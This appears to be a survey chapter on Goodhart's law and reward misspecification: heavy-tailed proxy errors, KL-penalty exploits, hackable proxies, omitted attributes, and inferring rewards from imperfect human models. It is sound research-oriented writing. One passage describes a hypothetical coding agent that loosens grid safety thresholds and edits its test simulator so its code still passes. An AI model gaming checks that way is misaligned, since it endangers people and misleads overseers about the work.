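In the examples with normal errors, very large errors are extremely rare. A normal error exceeds 3 standard deviations about once in 740 times, and 6 standard deviations about once in a billion. With some other distributions, the chance of a large error falls much more slowly. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, doubling x only divides that chance by eight, however large x already is.

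A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. Power laws such as 1/x³ are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed. A behaviour can get a high score because it is good, because its score has a large error, or both. A very high score usually comes from both when errors are normal, but one enormous error is often the likelier explanation when they are heavy-tailed.

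The table compares two robots. For both, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 3. The first robot's errors are normal, while the second's follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

| Inferred reward | Average true reward, normal errors | Average true reward, heavy-tailed errors |
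|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a behaviour's true reward is on average a quarter of its score, so a higher score always indicates a better behaviour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average true reward peaks at a score of around 3, and about one behaviour in twenty scores higher than that. Beyond the peak, the average true reward falls back towards 0, which is the average for a behaviour picked at random. A score of 20 is almost entirely error, but about one behaviour in 7,000 scores 20 or more, so a search through tens of thousands would probably find one.

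In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast the largest of n values grows with n when the chance of a value exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). A smaller θ means a heavier tail. The largest value grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is the square root of log n for normal errors (θ = 2) and the square of log n when θ = 1/2.

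### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi keep only the behaviours whose proxy reward is above a threshold m, and classify what can happen to the average true reward of those behaviours as m rises to its limit.

In the benign case, the average true reward still heads for its maximum, even though the proxy and the true reward become uncorrelated among the behaviours above the threshold. This happens when the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance. The average true reward is then close to

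(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the true reward, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the true reward makes up 80% of the score. If c = 1, so that better behaviours tend to have more inflated scores, the share falls to 71%. Either way, more selection gives the person more.

In the weak case, the average true reward never gets close to its maximum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and an independent error has an exponential distribution. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the behaviours that pass it increases at first and then stays constant. Once the threshold is above 1, every behaviour needs some error to pass. Raising the threshold by another point then reduces every behaviour's chance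 of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad behaviours that pass stays the same. Independent heavy-tailed errors also produce the weak case if the true reward is light-tailed, as with the second robot in the table.

In the strong case, selecting for a high proxy reward makes the average true reward fall to its lowest possible value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true reward is never below 0, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. Selecting for a high proxy reward therefore selects for large errors, and so for bad behaviour. Surprisingly, the average true reward falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. If the density of the errors falls like 1/x³, doubling the proxy-reward threshold cuts the average true reward to about a quarter, and if it falls like 1/x⁵, to about a sixteenth. The harm comes from the link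 between large errors and bad behaviour, so the heaviness of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward protects us less than we might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for power-law errors: it is unwise to select more narrowly than the top 49% of options when the correlation is 0.9, or the top 14% when it is 0.99. Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 picks roughly the top 1%, which would need a correlation of 0.99995 under the same rule.

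These results describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit. A real search stops somewhere, and an engineer cannot use them to judge whether a search over a thousand answers has gone too far. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is plausibly the default for heavily optimised general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is easier to accept, because the errors that matter are rare and measuring them requires the true reward. The first goes beyond the theorems, which show that the strong case is possible but not how common it is.

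### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model from exploiting its reward model's errors can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that in this case, no matter how high the target for average proxy reward or how small the allowed KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within that limit.

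Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A proxy reward above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion answers. Suppose a new policy produces such answers once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy reward by more than 10. The new policy's divergence from the reference policy is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), minus a small correction, which comes to 0.02 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for best-of-n sampling with only ten answers.

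If the reward has a light tail, a policy must move far from the reference policy to produce extremely high-scoring answers even occasionally. For example, if the reference policy's chance of scoring above t were e^(−t), producing answers that score above 10,000 once in a thousand times would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because the reference policy would almost never produce them.

The true reward hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that diverges very little from the reference policy must have nearly the same average true reward. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the person gains almost nothing. This part of the argument doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true reward. It carries over to language models because the effect of adding a word is certain and the reward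 depends only on the finished text.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training under the standard objective is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or apply a function with an upper limit to the average reward.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence averages logarithms, so making a rare behaviour a billion times more likely adds little to the divergence if the behaviour remains uncommon. Zhang and colleagues replace it with Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight, and prove that this limits the proxy reward a policy can reach. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 14 nats instead of 0.02.

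Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit.

That result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The score has normal errors with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre behaviour with a large error than from a behaviour truly worth 10. The average true reward of the selected behaviours therefore doesn't keep growing as the score threshold rises.

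Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 random strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and gain only two or three hundredths of a point, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward for little divergence.

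This is reassuring about those two models, but it measures the tail of the scores, not of the errors, and a search can miss the worst cases. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the gold reward, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models depend on the true reward, so that answers with highly inflated scores also tend to be bad.

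### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, can occur just from selecting the options that score highest on the proxy. The other two depend on changing the system being measured or on how someone else behaves.

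Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a good sign. In an example from Gao and colleagues, long answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their findings might not hold for more capable models.

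Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. The proxy is the true reward plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say this cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning can overcome it. The two claims concern different losses, missing the best option and overestimating the chosen one. With 100 routes, shrinking its estimates towards the average lets the robot correctly predict that its choice is worth 1.77, but doesn't help it find the route worth 2.5. This variant isn't always mild, since heavy-tailed noise can leave the person no better off than if the robot had picked at random.

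Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The proxy may rest on a model that is too simple, such as the straight line that kept rising after the real outcome had fallen to zero. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

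Shrinkage helps much less here. A robot can learn from ordinary behaviour how noisy its estimates are, but the correction it learns will be wrong if errors are larger, or consistently in one direction, among the highest-scoring behaviours. For instance, the cup-carrying robot could not tell from its errors on routes like A and B how wrong it was about a route over the laptop.

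## When maximising an imperfect reward lowers the true one

A robot may overestimate the reward of the behaviour it picks and still leave the person better off than before. Whether the person ends up worse off depends on the size of the robot's errors, what the proxy leaves out, which behaviours are available to the robot, and how well the robot knows its surroundings. Three theoretical papers derive conditions under which a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. Their results are theorems about idealised robots, not experiments on physical machines or language models.

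### Proxies that never reverse the person's ranking

Skalse and colleagues look for a proxy that is safe to optimise in the very strong sense that no change of policy that raises the proxy reward ever lowers the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the robot has two available policies, A and B, such that A has the higher proxy reward and B has the higher true reward, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still give the same value to policies whose true rewards differ. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is always unhackable but useless, and Skalse and colleagues set such trivial cases aside.

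They consider every pair of policies, not only the best policy, because training often stops before reaching the best policy, and nobody can predict which policies it will produce along the way.

If the cleaning robot's three rooms are each worth 1 point to the person, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the person likes the first set at least as much. The attic-only proxy from the earlier regret example is hackable, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be unhackable or hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together)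 above the kitchen alone.

These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer unhackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, while the person gets 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second is better for the person.

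The general reason is that a policy's value, as with feature totals, is a sum of visit counts, each multiplied by its reward. A visit count is how often, on average, the policy takes a particular action in a particular state, with later visits discounted. We can picture each policy as a point in a space with one coordinate per visit count, and each reward function as a direction in which value increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. A robot that can randomise can take such a step from almost any policy, because slightly changing its probabilities gives another policy. For example, if it cleans each room half the time, it can clean the attic 1% more often and the kitchen 2% less often, which raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

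Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can use any randomised policy and neither reward is trivial, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward or slightly wrong is therefore hackable if it changes the ranking at all. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that hardly randomise, because each of these sets contains a policy that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

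The result is different if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward then always exists. To find one, we gradually change the true reward into a reward that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. We stop just before the first reversal, where the two policies in that pair must tie.

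*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. In the simplest case, the person ranks two policies, and a proxy that doesn't treat them as equal must either agree with that ranking or reverse it.

The finite case offers limited practical help. Constructing a proxy this way requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have, and very few such proxies may exist. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four policies that never randomise. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a reward function can tie only one of the six pairs of policies without changing the rest of the ranking.

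### Reversals that do no harm

The definition also counts many harmless cases as failures. Suppose the robot has time to clean the whole house, and its proxy reward is 5 for the kitchen and 1 each for the attic and bedroom, while the person values all three equally. This proxy is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the kitchen alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the person would prefer. But cleaning all three rooms maximises both the proxy and the true reward, so a robot that completes its search has zero regret.

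Some reversals are also too small to matter, and others involve behaviour the robot would never find. The definition treats a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as seriously as the opposite. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter if its proxy gives no credit for that. They do worry about simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward, because a robot may find one early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then lose true reward as training continues.

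They accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to reward hacking. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or giving more weight to the policies that training is likely to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the optimised policy with an ordinary reference policy, a test that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict.

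The theorem still limits what designers can expect from an inferred reward. Unless the reward ranks policies exactly as the person does, a higher score does not guarantee a better policy. This applies even to narrow tasks, because a reward for washing dishes is also a proxy for everything else the person cares about. Any assurance has to come from limiting which policies the robot can reach, limiting how hard it searches, or checking the result. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

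### Leaving out something the person values

The proxy that overvalued the kitchen was harmless because the robot had time for every room. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose resources are limited and whose proxy omits some of what the person values.

Such omissions are normal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People who write contracts cannot foresee everything, don't want to pay to draft terms for every case, and leave out terms that no court could check. Designers of reward functions leave things out for similar reasons, and also because no known method can teach some things to a robot.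 Law and custom fill many of the gaps in a contract between people, but a robot has nothing comparable unless someone builds it in.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy reward includes only some of these attributes.

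Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

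Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The true reward is then highest when all four attributes are set to 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a true reward of 20. A system that maximises the proxy uses the whole budget on two attributes, raising each to √50, or about 7.07, for a true reward of 14.1. The table shows one path to that point from a state with high diversity and well-being.

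| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true reward rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting point. Between the fourth and fifth rows, the proxy rises by only about 0.14 points, while the true reward falls by almost 2.

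Diversity and well-being end at zero because, if either were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for revenue or engagement, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any proxy that always rewards more of the listed attributes, provided the optimisation settles to a final state.

This outcome may still be better than the starting state. If all four attributes had started at 2, the true reward would have risen from 8 to 14.1. The regret is 5.9 points regardless of the starting state, but the person ends up worse off only if that state was worth more than 14.1.

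### When the loss has no limit

In that example the loss is limited because the attributes stop at zero. Suppose instead that there are two attributes, x and y, which both start at 0 and can fall far below it. The robot can always gain one unit of x by giving up one unit of y. The person gets 1 − e⁻ˣ points from x and 1 − e⁻ʸ points from y, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before, and each further unit lost takes away more. If the robot maximises x alone, it keeps giving up y, and the true reward falls from 0 to −1.1 after one unit, −18 after three and −146 after five. The gain from x can never exceed 1 point, but the loss from y keeps growing for as long as the robot can reduce y.

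Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, for any level of true reward, however low, the possible states worth at least that much must all lie within some fixed distance of one another. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, a robot that pushes any incomplete proxy reward as high as it will go eventually takes the true reward below that level, whatever search method it uses.

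The condition on possible states typically holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true reward gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. They show that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both the true reward and the resources used, and the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible. Without diminishing returns, there may be no loss. In the two-attribute example, if the person's reward were x + y, every trade would leave it at zero.

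Real attributes, such as a community's well-being, have some lowest level. In practice, an "unlimited" fall means a fall to that level, which may be slightly annoying or disastrous.

The model also assumes that improving one attribute never makes it easier to improve another. In reality, users who feel well may stay longer and bring in more ad revenue, so maximising revenue could also protect their wellbeing. This protection could still fail if there were a more profitable way to keep people watching.

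Many learned rewards give an attribute too little weight rather than ignoring it completely, and this lowers the true reward much less. If the recommendation proxy gave diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two attributes, maximising it would yield a true reward of 19.0. But with a tenth of the weight, the true reward would be 15.5, not far above the 14.1 from leaving them out.

The theorem describes the end of a long optimisation, but the table shows that the person may gain a good deal before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in the proxy reward also raise the true reward if the proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state and the robot reduces other attributes only when it needs the resources. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to list until all four attributes reach 5, after which the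 proxy would have to change. Without the second condition, a robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so even its first step could do harm.

Another protection is to keep the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being had stayed at 6, revenue and engagement could each have risen from 2 to 3.7, for a true reward of 19.5. But the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody thought to list.

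### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that adding a missing attribute to the reward each time an omission causes trouble will not be enough if the robot is sufficiently capable. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

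In their model, an outcome is a complete history of what the robot observes, such as every prompt, test result and log. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the robot brought it about, which is what they mean by a consequentialist objective. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The robot gets a fixed proxy for the true reward from some information the designer supplies. It then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

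Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its true reward falls below a safety threshold, which they set between the average true rewards of two robots that don't know what people want. The first is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which also knows nothing about the world. It would fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is a highly capable robot that knows a great deal about the world and maximises an arbitrary reward. It might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

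Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), measures the damage on a different scale. They compare what would happen if nobody deployed a robot with a history of the world unrelated to what people want. In a small grid world, these are worth 7.8 and 0 on average, so a robot that leaves the person with 3.9 has undone half of what was good about the world without it. A robot that knocks over a vase also does harm, but undoes very little. They prefer this scale to one that runs down to the worst possible outcome because they are concerned with robots that have the wrong goal, not malicious ones.

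The main theorem in the earlier paper gives the least information that a fixed proxy must carry about the true reward if the robot's average true reward is to reach the safety threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / a,

where D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline equal to the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable robot could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest attainability. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b.

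Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Only a fraction b are safe, and we can't learn anything about one outcome from another. Only a fraction a will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. This is like dealing all the outcomes at random into 1/a piles. The environment determines which pile is attainable, and the robot takes the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward.

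The designer can't predict which pile the robot will get, so for the robot to be safe with probability t, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in a fraction t of the piles. Information about one pile doesn't help with the others, so the total information needed is the number of piles multiplied by the information needed for each.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.01. With no information about a pile, its top outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

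0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If the attainability is one in a million, there are a million piles, and the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Size as a computer file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always attainable) | 2.3 bits | less than a byte |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
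| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |

A person's choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information. A large company could collect 2.3 million choices, but 2.3 trillion would require about 290 from every person alive. The other quantities matter much less. For example, cutting the baseline term by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001, raises the requirement only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits per pile. So whether the theorem should worry us depends almost entirely on attainability.

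Marklund and colleagues think attainability is tiny for the coding agent. Describing one complete history might take terabytes, and hardly any particular history will be attainable. The designer would need a contingency plan listing many safe outcomes, and the robot would go down the list until it reached one it could bring about. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggest that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

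### Independent outcomes

The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the time stamp on a log file. Real preferences are much more regular. The cup-carrying robot could learn about every route from one choice, because a few weights determined the reward of all of them. Identifying the right reward among the six candidates in that example takes about 2.6 bits of information, however rarely any particular route is attainable.

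Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in a second theorem by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the robot can reach at least one outcome in a given group. They argue this may not help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the requirement doesn't fall.

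That argument relies on an extreme case. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The robot then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the minimum information falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Reality probably lies between these cases. A capable robot might rarely be able to produce one exact sequence of log entries but nearly always be able to produce some sequence in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. The theorem does not settle the difficult question of whether designers can describe such a group without loopholes.

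### A robot that knows its environment

The theorem also assumes that the robot knows exactly how its environment responds to each policy. A robot that knows less is less able to reach extreme outcomes, which is why Marklund and colleagues see stopping training early as a protection.

However, a robot with a partly wrong model of the world can fail even if its reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' first theorem to this case. If two world models each make some policies better than others, but don't rank all randomised policies in the same order, they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders. Even with a finite list of policies, there is no general guarantee of avoiding such a reversal.

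The possible damage grows quickly as the robot plans further ahead. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the robot's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, a return can be at most 10 points. By the paper's formula, if two policies rank in opposite orders in the robot's model and in the real world, the gap between their returns cannot exceed 0.09 points in both. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100 points and the limit rises to 9. A small error about the world can therefore cause a large mistake in a long plan, so a robot's ignorance is not a dependable safeguard.

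### A proxy that never changes

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer fixes the proxy before the robot learns about its environment, which is why the proxy has to cover so many piles. A designer who could wait to see which outcomes were attainable would need to judge only those. Marklund and colleagues call continued learning of human preferences a promising solution.

The result is also limited to robots that maximise a reward for outcomes. It doesn't cover systems that imitate people, because their actions are judged directly during training. Nor does it clearly apply to today's language models. Their developers usually stop training early and then fix the parameters, so the models aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the models might behave as though they were.

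### Goldilocks' Law

Even a proxy that carries very little information can help if the robot doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The robot starts with an even mixture of the best policies it could choose without knowing anything about its environment or the person. It then maximises the usual KL-penalised objective for training language models, with this mixture as the reference policy. The strength of the penalty is 1/λ, so a larger λ means harder optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero make the person better off than under the starting mixture. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

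The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, so a small η means the proxy carries little information about the true reward. When λ is zero, the robot follows the starting mixture of policies. As λ begins to rise, the average true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance of true value among the starting policies. For example, if half of the mixture has a true value of 0 and half has a true value of 1, the variance is 0.25. With η = 0.1, the true reward at first rises by 0.025 per unit of λ.

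This guarantees some improvement, though perhaps very little, and doesn't identify which λ to use. The guarantee also requires the noise to be unrelated to the true reward. If a proxy overrates bad policies strongly enough, the true reward falls from the start of optimisation.

### Comparing the three results

In all three theories, the danger arises when a robot has many behaviours to choose from and can search through them. An unhackable proxy can exist when the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, a recommendation system that cannot affect diversity or well-being can't sacrifice them, and a robot that stays near its starting mixture can benefit from even a very poor proxy. However, each of these restrictions may rule out the behaviour the person would like best.

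The theories differ most on how hard it is to repair the proxy. In the recommendation example, a designer who thought of all four attributes could eliminate the loss by marking each as important with a single yes or no, though thinking of them is the hard part. In Marklund and colleagues' world, no short list would be enough, because each outcome or group of outcomes is good or bad independently of the rest. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect ranking, even though some of the errors this rules out would never affect anyone.

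Skalse and colleagues assume the least, and their theorem covers almost every inferred reward. But it doesn't predict whether the person will lose anything, or how much. Marklund and colleagues predict a severe loss, but only if human preferences are so irregular that judging some outcomes reveals little about others. Human preferences seem more regular than that, although nobody can rule out important exceptions among outcomes not yet imagined.

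Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions are the easiest to recognise in practice, since designers leave out things people value and resources are limited. Their model also makes a testable prediction. The true reward should rise while the robot uses spare resources or improves what the person most wants more of, then fall once raising the proxy further requires taking too much from something the proxy ignores.

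## Errors in the robot's model of the person

An inferred reward can be wrong because the robot's model of how the person makes choices is inaccurate. No model of a person is exactly right, because people plan badly, forget things, overlook options and act on false beliefs. A robot whose model ignores this will treat the resulting mistakes as evidence of what the person wants.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

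Suppose a person always steers the robot arm around the laptop. They probably dislike having coffee carried over it. But they would steer the same way if they loved it and always picked the worst route by their own standards, or if they didn't care and avoided the laptop out of habit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how well or badly the person pursues what they want. Each row of the table pairs a reward with a planner, and all three pairs produce the same behaviour.

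| Laptop weight | Person's planner | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Picks the best route | Avoid the laptop |
| +10 | Picks the worst route | Seek out the laptop |
| 0 | Avoids the laptop whatever the reward | Ignore the laptop |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that connects the two. Their proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

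Ng and Russell had found that even perfect behaviour fits many rewards, but watching a person in more environments can resolve much of that ambiguity. More observation doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the competing explanations still predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions. If the robot starts out thinking the sensible planner is 99 times as likely as the perverse one, it will still think so after a million observations. This doesn't affect its predictions of the person, but it matters a great deal when the robot acts on the reward.

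### Why simplicity does not settle it

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not lead the robot to the right reward. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

A planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour must together reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that just stores the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes them perfectly rational by definition. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

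A realistic description would be longer, because it would have to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. But the result about opposite rewards doesn't need the conjecture, and it is more worrying, because a robot that maximised the opposite reward would do whatever the person liked least.

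They don't conclude that reward learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Even modest assumptions rule out the worst candidate rewards. Assuming that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random rules out the opposite of their true reward, and assuming that they sometimes make mistakes rules out a reward under which everything they do is optimal.

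These assumptions still leave many possible rewards, so the robot needs a more specific model of the person. Noisy rationality is one such model, but it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. The robot could also learn the person's planner from data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and co-workers tried this using demonstrations from similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

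### When a small modelling error causes a large reward error

Hong and colleagues ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the human model is nearly right. They measure the human model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and those the model predicts, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward weights.

In the worst case, a robot with a nearly perfect model of the person can still infer a reward far from the true one. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions, in every situation and under every reward, but whose true reward weights are at least half the full range away from the inferred ones.

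Their example amounts to a dial from 0 to 1, where the unknown reward weight is the person's favourite setting. The robot assumes the person is noisily rational, which is nearly true. But if their favourite is very close to 0, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny range at the top. If the model gives that range a one-in-a-trillion chance, the person picks from it about once in a thousand times, and the divergence between the model and the person's behaviour is only 0.02 nats, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors. If the robot sees a single choice and it falls in that range, the robot infers a favourite near 1, although the true favourite is near 0.

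This construction requires a remarkable coincidence, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. This person would produce the misleading evidence only once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the result unlikely to matter in practice, and they prove a more encouraging one for the average over possible evidence:

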